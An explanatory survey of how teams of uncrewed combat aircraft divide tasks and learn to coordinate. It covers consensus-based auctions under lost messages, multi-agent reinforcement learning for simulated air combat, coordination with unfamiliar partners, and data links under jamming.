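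Having one aircraft assign tasks to the others is a sensible compromise for four or six aircraft flying close together, but the weak point is replacing that leader. The aircraft can carry a list of who takes over, but the new leader may not have the latest reports. If jamming splits the group in two, each half may end up with its own leader, and both leaders may assign the same target.

### An auction without an auctioneer

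The best-known distributed method comes from MIT. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two versions: the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), for one task per aircraft, and the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), for several. The aircraft reach consensus by repeatedly comparing their lists of winners with their neighbours' until all the lists match.

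In the simpler version, each aircraft records the highest bid it has received for each task and which aircraft made it. It then repeats two steps.

1. **Bid.** If the aircraft has no task, it looks for tasks where its own score beats the highest bid on record. It picks the one with its highest score and records that score as its bid.
2. **Compare.** The aircraft exchanges its record with those in radio range and keeps the higher bid for each task. If another aircraft has outbid it, it gives up the task and bids again in the next round. A fixed rule, such as "the lower serial number wins", settles ties.

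With the scores above, and every aircraft in range of the others, the auction runs like this:

- **Round 1.** All three aircraft bid for T1, at 10, 9 and 8. After the exchange, all three records show A as the winner, so B and C give up T1.
- **Round 2.** B can't beat 10 on T1, so it bids 5 for T2. C bids 7 for T2 and wins it.
- **Round 3.** B now has only T3 left and bids 3. Nobody bids more.

The result is A-T1, C-T2, B-T3, with a total of 20. The team misses the best answer because each bid contains so little information. A bids 10 for T1, but the others can't tell from that bid that A could do T2 almost as well. If A moved to T2, it would lose one point, and B and C would gain five between them.

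The process always settles. No aircraft can beat the highest score in the table, so once that bid has reached every aircraft, its task is assigned for good. The same argument then applies to the highest score among the remaining aircraft and tasks. If all the aircraft can hear each other, three tasks take at most three rounds. If they fly in a line and the middle one has to relay messages, each bid may need two rounds to reach every aircraft, so the limit is six. A person would get the same result by circling the largest number in the table, crossing out its row and column, and repeating.

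### Bundles of tasks

In CBBA, each aircraft builds a *bundle*, an ordered list of tasks it plans to do. It adds one task at a time, and its bid for each task is the *marginal gain*, the amount the task would add to its route's total score if inserted at the best point. The aircraft then exchange bids as before. The messages also carry time stamps, so aircraft B can tell whether C's information about A is more recent than its own.

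When aircraft bid on bundles of tasks, one lost bid can set off a series of changes across the team. Suppose an aircraft has added T4, T5 and T6 to its bundle in that order, and another aircraft outbids it for T4. The first aircraft gives up all three, because it calculated its bids for T5 and T6 assuming it would also fly T4. It can submit new bids for T5 and T6, but by then other aircraft may have claimed them and changed their own routes.

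### The promise of at least half

Choi and colleagues proved that their auctions reach a conflict-free assignment and that, under certain conditions, its total value is at least half of the best possible total.

When each aircraft takes only one task, the bound can be proved as follows. If the auction leaves out a pairing from the best arrangement, it must have already assigned that aircraft or that task in a pairing with at least as high a score. Each auction pairing uses one aircraft and one task, so it can rule out at most two pairings from the best arrangement. The best total therefore can't be more than twice the auction's total.

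The example does much better than this, with 20 out of 24, or 83%. But an auction can also end up close to half of the best possible total. If A scores 10 for T1 and 9 for T2, while B scores 9 for T1 and 0 for T2, the auction gives T1 to A and leaves B with T2, which it can't do. The total is 10, while giving T2 to A and T1 to B would score 18.

The promise depends on two conditions, which a mission can easily break:

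- **Diminishing marginal gains.** A task must never become more valuable to an aircraft because it already has other tasks. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Fuel costs can break it. If two targets lie side by side 60 kilometres away, either one alone costs a long flight, but the second costs almost nothing once the aircraft is going to the first.
- **A connected network.** Every aircraft must be able to reach every other, through relays if necessary. The links may come and go, as long as bids keep getting through to everyone.

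*Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) points out that when the first condition fails, the team loses the guarantee and may also fail to agree.

The difficulty is greatest when a task's requirements change during the mission and nobody can write down the dependencies beforehand. That paper studies such cases.

Designers can partly repair this by adjusting ("warping") bids before they are sent. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) does this when it uses CBBA to divide observations among satellites, because its scores break the first condition. A common method is to cap each new bid at the lowest bid already in the bundle. The satellites can then still agree, but this doesn't restore the guarantee of half the best score.

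Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the total score, which depends on developers' scoring rules and sensor data. If all the aircraft have the wrong position for a target, the auction is still guaranteed to reach at least half of the best possible total, but the scores are calculated from that wrong position.

### Bidding without a shared clock

In the original design of CBBA, the aircraft work in step: they all bid, then they all compare bids. *Decentralized task allocation for dynamic environments*, an MIT thesis, notes that this synchronisation is difficult to enforce in a decentralised team. Someone has to coordinate the timing, and even the fastest aircraft has to wait for the slowest communication link.

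The thesis developed an asynchronous version, ACBBA, in which each aircraft bids when it is ready and handles messages as they arrive. Time stamps show which information is newer, and rules about what to repeat reduce message traffic. This matters because aircraft that run the original CBBA unchanged over an asynchronous channel have to broadcast frequently, as Johnson, Ponda and colleagues explain in *Improving the Efficiency of a Decentralized Tasking Algorithm for UAV Teams*. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) still describes CBBA's messages as a possible bottleneck for large teams or low-bandwidth channels, especially when tasks keep changing.

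Without a shared clock, the aircraft also find it harder to tell when the auction is over, because a higher bid may still be on its way from the far end of the group. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) therefore compares global agreement across the team with local agreement. Waiting for the whole team to agree may take too long, but an aircraft that acts on local agreement may set off for a target that another aircraft has already won.

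### Tasks that need several aircraft at once

The tasks described so far each need one aircraft, but an attack may need both a jammer and a missile carrier. Neither aircraft's bid then makes sense without the other's. The missile carrier's score for the attack might be 10 with a jammer and 0 without one. Assigning the jammer therefore makes the attack more valuable to the missile carrier, which breaks the condition of diminishing gains.

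Choi, Whitten and How (2010), in *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints*, extended CBBA to mixed teams whose rules of engagement require aircraft to cooperate on some tasks. Whitten, Choi and colleagues, in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, went on to tasks whose value depends on whether, or when, somebody does another task. They introduced two ways of bidding:

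- A *pessimistic* bidder waits until the other half of the job has a winner. This is safe when only one half depends on the other, for example when a drone should assess the damage only if another is going to attack.
- An *optimistic* bidder claims its half in the hope that a partner will turn up, and lets go if none does after a set number of tries.

If a jammer and a missile carrier need each other for a task and both bid pessimistically, each waits for the other to bid first, so neither ever does. Optimistic bidding lets them get started, but each may turn down other work while waiting for a partner that never comes. *Learning Policies for Dynamic Coalition Formation in Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) instead trains robots in simulation to form such groups. The next section covers learned coordination.

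### When an aircraft drops out of contact

If A in the earlier example loses contact before the three aircraft have agreed on anything, it still has its own scores, receives no competing bids and takes T1. B and C hold the auction without A. B wins T1 with 9, and C takes T2 with 7. A and B now both watch T1, and no aircraft watches T3. The useful total is 17, counting T1 once at A's score of 10.

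B and C haven't made a mistake. If the enemy had shot A down, B-T1 and C-T2 would be the best assignment for two aircraft, with a total of 16. But B and C can't tell by radio whether A has been destroyed or has only gone silent.

If A drops out after everyone has recorded its bid, the opposite problem appears. The bid of 10 for T1 stays on the others' records, and B's 9 can't beat it, so T1 may go unwatched because an aircraft that no longer exists has won it. The software therefore needs a time limit after which it erases a silent aircraft's bids. Here is what B and C get from each choice:

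| | A is working but silent | A is gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep A's bid** | 20 | 10 |
| **Erase A's bid** | 17 | 16 |

Erasing the bid gives the better average only if the chance that A is still working is below two in three. So the right time limit depends on how often the enemy jams aircraft and how often it destroys them, and nobody will know either rate well at the start of a war.

The aircraft can avoid bidding altogether if each holds a copy of the whole score table and runs the central planner's calculation itself. With identical tables, all three would find the arrangement that totals 24 without exchanging bids. But suppose A discovers a sensor fault that cuts its score for T2 from 9 to 5, and the message telling the others gets lost. B and C still have the old table, which is now wrong in one of its nine scores. The best arrangement on A's table sends A to T1, but the best on the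 old table sends B to T1 and C to T3. A and B again go to the same place, and nobody takes T2.

### What happens when messages get lost

Recent simulations put numbers on these problems. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compared six methods on a grid where four robots have to visit ten targets. In one set of tests, five of the methods had to agree on a plan before the robots moved. A plan counted as complete if every target appeared on exactly one robot's route, and as stable if it then stayed the same for more than ten rounds. These are the results out of 100 attempts:

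| Method | Complete / stable, no messages lost | Complete / stable, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| ACBBA, the asynchronous bundle auction | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| PI, which compares how much each task adds to a route | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| DGA, which evolves plans for the whole team | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |
| HIPC, which predicts what nearby robots will do and then checks | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
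| DMCHBA, in which every robot runs the same calculation | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The last row overstates DMCHBA's apparently large advantage over the auction. DMCHBA's robots all started with the same correct information and sent no allocation messages, so the simulated radio losses could not affect how they divided the tasks. Once the robots moved and had to learn from unreliable reports which targets were finished, DMCHBA averaged 1.7 duplicate visits per mission, against about 1.35 for HIPC and DGA. HIPC's result is more impressive because it does rely on messages and seems to need them less.

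The auction also did better in the moving tests than one would expect from the table. Averaged over 24 kinds of poor communication, the longest route that any ACBBA robot travelled was about 10% longer than under the best method. Robots that disagree at the start can still finish the job if they keep bidding as they go, though they waste some travel. The simulation made the tests easier for all the methods by never losing the messages that robots use to avoid colliding.

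Settings that work well on a good network can work poorly when messages are lost. A companion study, *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026), varied how many future tasks each robot could hold in its bundle. With perfect communication, ACBBA robots travelled least in total when they could hold up to twelve. When a quarter of the messages were lost, the best limit was two, and keeping the limit at twelve meant 14.4% more travel. A longer bundle contains more claims that can go out of date. An air force that tunes its software on a test range with good communications might therefore choose a setting that works poorly in war.

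### Radios that rarely reach anyone

A short-range radio causes a different problem, because it can leave aircraft alone for most of a mission. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated ten drones that had to deliver supplies to thirty places before various deadlines, with radios that reached only 250 metres. These are the shares of feasible deliveries that each approach completed:

| Approach | Deliveries completed |
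|---|---|
| CBBA, every drone in contact | 82% |
| CBBA, short-range radios, plan fixed at launch | 59% |
| CBBA, short-range radios, auction repeated in flight | 71% |
| Territories fixed before launch, no auction | 72% |
| CC-OPI, short-range radios | 79% |

The result in the fourth row most weakens the case for a complex auction. Giving each drone its own area of the map did as well as repeating CBBA in flight, although the drones flew further without benefit. In a typical run of the repeated auction, tasks moved between drones 660 times, partly because a drone that loses one task must also give up the later ones.

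CC-OPI extends the PI method with an idea from the fixed territories. It lowers a drone's preference for distant tasks, stops other drones from taking a task that a drone has nearly reached, and relaxes the preference for nearby tasks when a deadline approaches and no other drone seems to be coming. With these changes, tasks passed from one drone to another about 19 times per run. When Liu and Zhang also dropped half of the messages that would otherwise have got through, the completion rate barely changed, though wasted flying rose by about 17%. They didn't test the destruction of a drone, which is probably the most important case for an air force.

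Other methods do not require team-wide agreement. In *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (Mendoza, Su and colleagues, 2026), each drone chooses the task that adds most to the value it can see locally. In simulated parcel deliveries with up to 100 drones, this method completed a competitive share of tasks with less computation than the alternatives, under both full and sparse communication.

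Fast jets with good radios would rarely be as isolated as Liu and Zhang's drones, so Lott and Honary's tests of lost messages are probably the closer comparison for a CCA team. But these simulations don't include an enemy, who could jam communications just as the aircraft are dividing up targets or put out decoys that attract high bids. The results are therefore good evidence of which methods are fragile, but much weaker evidence of how well the sturdier ones would do in combat.

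### What military aircraft actually use

Air forces and their suppliers disclose very little about how their aircraft divide tasks. The public record doesn't establish whether any of the three companies competing to supply the CCA's mission software uses CBBA, a leader aircraft, a central planner or a mixture. Accounts of earlier flight tests, such as those in DARPA's CODE programme for drones that collaborate under jamming, mostly describe what the aircraft did, not the algorithm that divided the work. CBBA's prominence in research is therefore not evidence that any fielded aircraft uses it.

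Watching uncrewed aircraft is not enough to tell how they divide tasks. If one drone takes over a lost drone's target, the reassignment might have come from a computer on the ground, a leader, an auction or a list written before take-off. A buyer could learn more by cutting the ground link during a test, then removing the aircraft that seems to be leading, and seeing whether the others still reassign tasks.

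When aircraft from different companies divide tasks by auction, the numbers they bid have to mean the same thing. If one company's software scores tasks out of 100 and another's out of 10, the first company's aircraft will win nearly every task, including those the others could do better. A standard message format would let these bids arrive correctly but would not make them comparable.

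## How do aircraft learn to fight as a team?

An auction works only if somebody has written a sensible score for each task. Engineers can do that for a stretch of coast, but it is much harder in air combat, where the value of a left turn may depend on what an opponent does a minute later. Many researchers therefore use *reinforcement learning*, in which the software practises in a simulator. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. In *multi-agent* reinforcement learning, several aircraft learn at the same time. Each one receives only its own sensor readings and chooses only its own actions, but its success also depends on what the others do.

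Learning to fight as a team takes a lot of practice. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) present an open-source simulator of combat beyond visual range and use it to train a pair of aircraft for about 22.5 million steps. At the simulator's usual 0.4 seconds per step, that is about 104 days of continuous fighting. The simulator runs two-against-two fights about 57 times faster than real time on one desktop processor, so the same practice takes roughly two days.

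### A fight that no aircraft sees whole

The standard mathematical model is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). The aircraft make their own decisions (decentralised), none of them knows the full situation (partially observable), and what happens next depends only on the present situation and the actions taken in it (Markov). *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines the model as a tuple, a list of the seven things that specify a problem:

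**⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O⟩**

- **I** is the set of aircraft.
- **S** is the set of possible states of the whole fight, including every aircraft's position, speed and remaining missiles.
- **Aᵢ** is the set of actions open to aircraft i, such as "turn left" or "fire".
- **T** gives the probability that the aircraft's combined actions turn one state into another.
- **R** is the reward for a state and a combination of actions. The whole team gets the same number.
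- **Ωᵢ** is the set of observations that aircraft i might receive, such as "radar contact ahead".
- **O** gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the new state and the actions that led to it.

Each aircraft needs a *policy*, a rule that turns the history of its own observations into an action. The goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward over the mission.

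Learning to fight as a team is hard because the number of possible joint plans grows very quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose each of two aircraft can only attack or hold, and its radar reports only "contact" or "nothing". A plan for three decisions consists of seven choices: one action for the start, one for each of the two possible first reports, and one for each of the four possible pairs of reports. Each aircraft therefore has 2⁷ = 128 possible plans, and the two together have 16,384. With five decisions there are about 4.6 quintillion combinations, and with ten the number has 616 digits.

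Good algorithms can skip most of these plans in easy cases, but *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; published earlier in a journal, in 2002) proved that no algorithm can be fast in every case. With two or more aircraft, the problem is complete for a class called nondeterministic exponential time. The worst cases will most likely need *doubly exponential* time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in the count above. A single aircraft with an equally poor view needs only exponential time.

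A single aircraft only has to keep track of one estimate of how likely each state is, which summarizes its whole history. With two aircraft, that estimate generally isn't enough, because aircraft A's best action also depends on what aircraft B has seen, which A doesn't know. If the aircraft could share every observation instantly, they would face the easier problem of a single controller.

The problem also gets easier when the aircraft don't affect one another. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it drops to NP-complete if each aircraft's movements and observations are independent of the others' and their combined observations reveal the full state. An NP-complete problem is still hard, but much less so. Four aircraft patrolling separate sectors come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but two aircraft fighting the same opponents don't.

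### Training together, flying apart

Researchers therefore train neural networks to find good policies, without proof that these are the best. Most of the air-combat studies use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. The training software can use the full state of the fight, which the simulator provides, but the policy that each aircraft will carry gets only what that aircraft could observe.

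A common method is *multi-agent proximal policy optimisation* (MAPPO). It trains two networks: an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward is still to come. One round goes like this:

1. The aircraft fight many simulated battles, all using the same actor, and the software records what each one observed, did and received.
2. The critic, which receives the full state, learns to predict the total reward from each point onwards.
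3. For every action, the software calculates the *advantage*, which in its simplest form is the reward that followed minus the reward that the critic had predicted.
4. The software adjusts the actor so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

After training, engineers no longer need the critic, and each aircraft flies with a copy of the actor.

The fourth step needs a brake, because a few lucky battles could otherwise change the actor too much. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let Â be its advantage. MAPPO maximises the average of

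**min( ρ × Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â )**

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose the critic predicts 40 points, an aircraft turns away from a missile, and 70 points follow. The advantage is 30. If the old actor made that turn 10% of the time and ε is 0.2, the formula gives no further gain for raising the figure above 12% in this round.

### Credit for a shared result

Suppose aircraft A flies towards an enemy to draw its missile, and aircraft B shoots the enemy down from the side. If only B gets a reward, training will teach A not to act as bait. If both get the same reward, A is also rewarded for battles in which it did nothing useful. Working out how much each aircraft contributed is the *credit assignment* problem. A critic, which estimates future reward during training, helps if it receives the full state, because it can give A's new position a high value before B has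 fired. Other methods, such as QMIX, split an estimate of the team's expected reward into a part for each aircraft.

Designers also add smaller rewards along the way, since victory comes too late and too rarely for the aircraft to learn much from it alone. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) gives an aircraft more points at each step the more directly it points at the nearest enemy and the closer that enemy is, and deducts points when a missile approaches. These rewards speed up learning, but they also mean the designers chose some of the "learned" tactics. The setup is also no longer strictly a Dec-POMDP, because the aircraft don't share a single reward.

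### One network for tactics, others for flying

A fighter's controls need adjusting many times a second, while a decision to attack or retreat may hold for much longer. A network that handles both has to learn to fly before it can learn tactics. *Hierarchical* designs therefore use separate policies for tactics and flying.

In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio et al., 2025), three networks fly each aircraft. One attacks, one manoeuvres to get behind the enemy, and one escapes. A "commander" network picks among the three, using information about its own aircraft, the two nearest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft. Each aircraft runs its own commander, so the team has no leader. The simulator uses JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly, and the teams mix F-16s with older A-4s.

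The flying networks trained one against one, first against a simple aircraft that flew to random points, then against one that chased them, then against themselves, and finally against a mixture of earlier networks. The commanders then trained three against three. Each row below covers 1,000 test battles, and those neither won nor lost were draws. "SPO" and "PPO" are two ways of limiting how much each update can change the network, and the "flat" network does both the commanding and the flying.

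| Aircraft per side | Commander, SPO: won / lost | Commander, PPO: won / lost | Flat network: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% / 7% | 88% / 9% | 0% / 98% |
| 5 | 87% / 9% | 82% / 12% | 0% / 95% |
| 10 | 83% / 11% | 80% / 13% | 0% / 94% |

Commanders trained in three-against-three battles still won at ten against ten, because each one bases its decisions on only a few neighbours, however large the battle.

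The opponents flew with the same kinds of trained flying networks but chose among them at random, with fixed odds (70% attack, 20% positioning, 10% escape), so the 90% measures only how much better a trained choice of manoeuvre is than a random one. The comparison with the flat network is uneven, because that network faced skilled opponents from the start without the gradual training. Selmonaj and colleagues left out *ablation* tests, in which researchers remove one component at a time, so the zeros don't show how much of the advantage came from the hierarchy and how much from the earlier lessons.

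It's also unclear how much the aircraft worked as a team. Each one received rewards for its own kills and penalties for its own destruction, and the study doesn't test whether they did better together than they would have fighting separately.

### Two against two with missiles

Two studies from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which share three authors, cover combat with missiles and at longer distances. In both, two aircraft fight two others in an area of 200 by 100 kilometres, and each aircraft carries four missiles. The policy chooses from a short list of commands, such as "turn left by 30°", "climb" or "launch missile", and an autopilot flies the aircraft.

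Li, Liu and Gao's method, ACE-MAPPO, adds a form of evolution to MAPPO. Every 20 battles, the software makes five altered copies of the actor and has each fight ten battles. If the best copy clearly beats the current actor, the software blends some of that copy into the actor. The method also keeps a pool of up to 50 opponents and favours those that roughly match the learner's current strength. During training, the win rate settled at about 90%. In separate matches of 1,000 battles each, ACE-MAPPO beat plain MAPPO and three other learning methods.

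Li and colleagues removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Without the evolutionary step, learning started slowly, and without the reuse of valuable past battles, it improved more slowly. But when they replaced the changing opponents with one of fixed difficulty, the win rate was high. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the policy had learned to beat that one opponent rather than to fight well in general. A high win rate against a fixed opponent is therefore weak evidence of skill, in this study and in others.

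Each ACE-MAPPO aircraft receives 19 numbers: eight about itself, six about the nearest enemy and five about the nearest incoming missile. None describes its partner. During training, the critic receives information about both aircraft, so the pair can still learn habits that happen to fit together. In the air, however, neither aircraft can respond directly to what the other is doing or detect that both have picked the same target.

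In *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each aircraft receives its partner's distance, direction, relative speed and remaining missiles. A high-level policy assigns each aircraft a role, such as "leader" or "supporter", for a fixed period so that the two don't keep swapping. In one recorded battle, the supporter flew ahead to draw fire while the leader came round the side. Later, both fired at the same enemy.

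The designers taught the aircraft to concentrate fire in this way through an extra training exercise, although the paper calls the behaviour *emergent* because nobody explicitly rewarded it. In the exercise, the network has to name the best target, and a handwritten formula supplies the correct answers. The formula favours enemies that are close, that the aircraft has locked on radar, and that friendly missiles are already chasing.

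The 87% win rate in the paper's abstract is the highest that DRG-MAPPO reached during training. In a tournament among all the trained methods, with 200 battles for each pairing, it averaged 69.9%. The tournament figure is the better guide because it covers several opponents and isn't a peak value.

The paper's text and equations also differ on what information each aircraft uses. In the text, each aircraft acts on local observations alone, but in the equations, the policies that choose roles and actions take the full state of the battle as input. If the software follows the equations, the aircraft in the tests had information that would require excellent sensors and a reliable data link in a real fight.

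Sun and Tan trained pairs of aircraft in BVR Sim with MAPPO and a related method, and rewards rose with both. But they ran each method only once, and a run's result can depend heavily on its random starting point. They therefore call the runs an "integration check" and draw no conclusions about which method is better or whether the aircraft learned to coordinate. In the default settings, the policy decides when to fire but the simulator chooses the target and the weapon, so aircraft trained this way don't learn to divide up targets.

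### Easy opponents and honest sensors

None of these studies reports a fight against a human pilot. The opponents followed fixed rules, used random mixtures of the learner's own skills, or were other networks trained in the same simulator. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025), Selmonaj and colleagues connect their aircraft to VR-Forces, a simulation tool used by defence organisations, so that people can fly with or against the aircraft, but they report no results from human pilots yet.

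The simulated sensors and weapons also perform better than real ones. In Selmonaj and colleagues' simulation, guns reach 3.5 kilometres, several times the normal range of fighter guns, and have an 80% chance of destroying an aircraft in their zone at each simulation step. In the two Chinese studies, an aircraft under attack receives the incoming missile's distance and speed. Neither paper describes any errors in these readings, whereas real warning receivers usually give a direction and much less about distance. The BVR Sim paper acknowledges that the simulator's treatment of electronic warfare, communications, terrain and weather is incomplete.

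Deception is probably the most serious omission from the four studies. None describes opponents that use jamming or decoys to mislead the learner. A policy trained only on accurate sensor data has had no practice in handling false readings, and an enemy who works out how it responds could exploit that repeatedly.

BVR Sim hints at what happens when the real aircraft differs from the simulated one. Sun and Tan trained a policy on the F-16 for one-against-one fights, then used it unchanged on four other aircraft types against a fixed, rule-based opponent. It won 45.5% of battles on average with flight-control settings suited to each aircraft, but 13.2% with the F-16's settings. On the F-22, the win rate fell from 80% to zero. The tactics were the same, but the aircraft no longer carried out the policy's commands. Real flight adds delays, sensor faults and aerodynamic effects that the model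 lacks, and DARPA's ACE and AIR programmes exist partly to bridge this gap.

### Unfamiliar partners

A more specific problem arises when aircraft that trained separately have to work together. Suppose one company's pair learns that the aircraft with more missiles attacks while the other acts as bait, and another company's pair learns the reverse. Each convention works within its own pair, but the two conflict when a new team combines one aircraft from each. If the first company's aircraft has more missiles, both aircraft follow their training and attack, and nobody acts as bait. If it has fewer, both act as bait and nobody attacks.

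To measure how well agents work with unfamiliar partners, researchers use *cross-play*, in which they train several teams separately, even with the same method, and then mix the members. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that the results are often disappointing because training optimises how well agents work with their training partners rather than with strangers. The air-combat studies above largely avoid this problem because aircraft of the same type fly with copies of the same network. DRG-MAPPO's tournament, for example, mixes up the opponents but not the partners. Aircraft that share a network also share its faults.

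The research field for this problem is *ad hoc teamwork*. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced it in 2005 and Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists its three assumptions: the partners haven't coordinated beforehand, the learner can't control its teammates, and everybody is trying to cooperate. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) notes that in ordinary multi-agent learning, the learner usually controls every member of the team. A coalition commander with aircraft from three countries would be much closer to the ad hoc case.

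*AT-Drone* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test with drones. Four drones chased two or three others around obstacles, and some of the pursuers were partners that the learners had never encountered. Some of these unfamiliar partners flew at the nearest target, some followed flocking rules and others used separately trained networks. As the courses became harder, success rates fell, and the learners dropped further behind policies trained specifically for those partners. On the hardest course with mixed partners, drones trained by ordinary self-play had a collision rate of 56%. The rate was still 38% with the study's best method, which selects difficult combinations of partners during training.

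Li and colleagues tested whether a drone does better if it tries to predict its partners' actions, by adding a network that learned to reconstruct those actions. The network helped slightly or made no difference on the easier courses, and made things worse on the harder ones. They also flew their methods on real palm-sized drones in an area of 3.6 by 5 metres, where a motion-capture system supplied every position and computers on the ground made the decisions. These flights are good evidence that the policies can steer a real drone, but they hardly test what the drone can perceive for itself.

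*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) suggests that learners need not depend so heavily on their teammates. It studies mixed teams of drones and observers that have to cooperate with new partners without any adjustment period. In IPPO, each agent learns separately, without a shared critic. This may make agents less reliant on the habits of particular partners, but IPPO ranked near the bottom in the tests of ACE-MAPPO and DRG-MAPPO. Designers may therefore have to give up some performance with familiar partners to improve performance with new ones.

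### Leagues, varied training and written rules

In *self-play*, a policy learns by fighting copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a well-known weakness of this method, in which the policy adapts to its current opponent and forgets how to beat earlier ones. *AgilePE* (2026) reports that strategies collapsed in this way in simulated pursuits between drones. The usual remedy is a *league*, a stored collection of past versions of the policy and other opponents. *AgilePE* first drew past opponents at random, then prioritized the more instructive ones.

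Training against a league of varied opponents seems to help. In Selmonaj and colleagues' study, the F-16 attack network that had trained against mixed opponents beat an earlier version of itself in 64% of duels and lost 15%, although it had also trained for longer. But a league of opponents doesn't teach a policy to work with new partners. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew a quarter of its opponents from a varied league and the rest from earlier versions of the learner. The same study found that agents that had learned together coordinated only with the partners they had trained with.

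Some researchers train the learner with a collection of partners. A method called fictitious co-play trains many pairs from different random starting points and saves each at the beginning, middle and end of training, so the learner meets both clumsy and skilled partners. These may still not resemble the partners it meets later. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) finds that this method and another population-based one perform worse when the procedure for generating partners changes. Its own partners, which copy the limits of human perception and movement, held up better in simulation, but the test with people has not yet been done.

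Methods of this kind also pose a practical problem for air forces. They need the partners' policies, recordings of their behaviour or a model that can generate them, according to *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026). A company or an ally would have to share something close to its tactics before the aircraft flew together. *RecBayes* (2025) proposes a way to recognise a team during the mission without ever having access to its members' actions, which would suit secretive partners better.

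Varied simulation addresses both problems. Designers change the aircraft, weather or sensor errors from one battle to the next, hoping that reality will resemble one more variation. When Sun and Tan trained on all five aircraft types instead of one, the average win rate rose from 47% to 55%. The tests used the same five types, so they don't show how well the broader training would work with a sixth. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that varied surroundings may also help with unfamiliar partners, although a previous attempt to vary partners and surroundings together performed poorly with standard networks.

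Air forces could also leave less to learning. All of the missile simulations above already use an autopilot or conventional flight controller beneath the learned policy. A designer could go further and write down the conventions that partners need to share, such as who attacks and who acts as bait, while leaving the manoeuvres to the network. Two companies could then train their aircraft separately without guessing how the other's would behave. This would make the aircraft less flexible, and Selmonaj and colleagues warn that even their fixed set of flying networks may adapt poorly to new situations. Written roles also require each aircraft to track how many missiles its partner has left, which it can seldom do without a message.

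## How do the aircraft share information when links are jammed and software comes from different firms?

Even two aircraft with written roles have to tell each other how many missiles they have left, and a working team has to exchange much more:

- **Positions**: where each aircraft is and how it is moving, along with its fuel, weapons and faults.
- **Tracks**: estimates of where other objects are and how they are moving, each with a measure of how large the error may be.
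- **Intentions**: the route or role that each aircraft has adopted.
- **Bids**: each aircraft's scores for tasks, if the team divides them by auction.

The messages that aircraft send each other about tracks are short. A track needs six numbers for position and velocity in three dimensions, and 21 more for the likely errors in those six and how the errors are related. At four bytes per number, a track takes 108 bytes. If four aircraft each send twenty tracks every second, they need about 70 kilobits per second, while a single video stream may need several thousand. A team can therefore keep coordinating over a link that is much too slow for a pilot to fly a drone by its camera.

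### Beams and meshes

A simple antenna transmits in all directions, so any partner or enemy in range can receive the message. A *directional* data link concentrates the signal into a beam, so more of the power reaches the partner, and an enemy outside the beam has trouble detecting the signal. The receiving antenna also picks up less jamming from other directions.

It is difficult for the aircraft to know where to point their beams. A beam ten degrees wide is about 3.5 kilometres across at a distance of 20 kilometres, and a partner crossing it at 300 metres per second leaves it about six seconds after passing the centre. The aircraft therefore need up-to-date positions to maintain the link, but they share those positions over the same link. If they lose each other, they have to search with the beam or broadcast in all directions, which may reveal where they are.

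In a *mesh network*, every radio can forward messages for the others, and the network finds another route when a link breaks. Four aircraft have six possible links between them, and three can be enough to connect them all. *CODE*, DARPA's summary of its programme for drones that collaborate under jamming, describes a plan to fly several stand-in aircraft with mesh radios alongside simulated ones. DARPA wanted software that could cope with low bandwidth and broken links and be added cheaply to existing drones.

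### What jamming does to a link

Losey (2023), in *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, quotes Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who took it as given that in places "our communications are going to break and fail". Before a link fails completely, though, it usually gets slower and shorter. A standard formula from information theory gives the highest data rate that a link can carry:

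**C = B × log₂(1 + S / N)**

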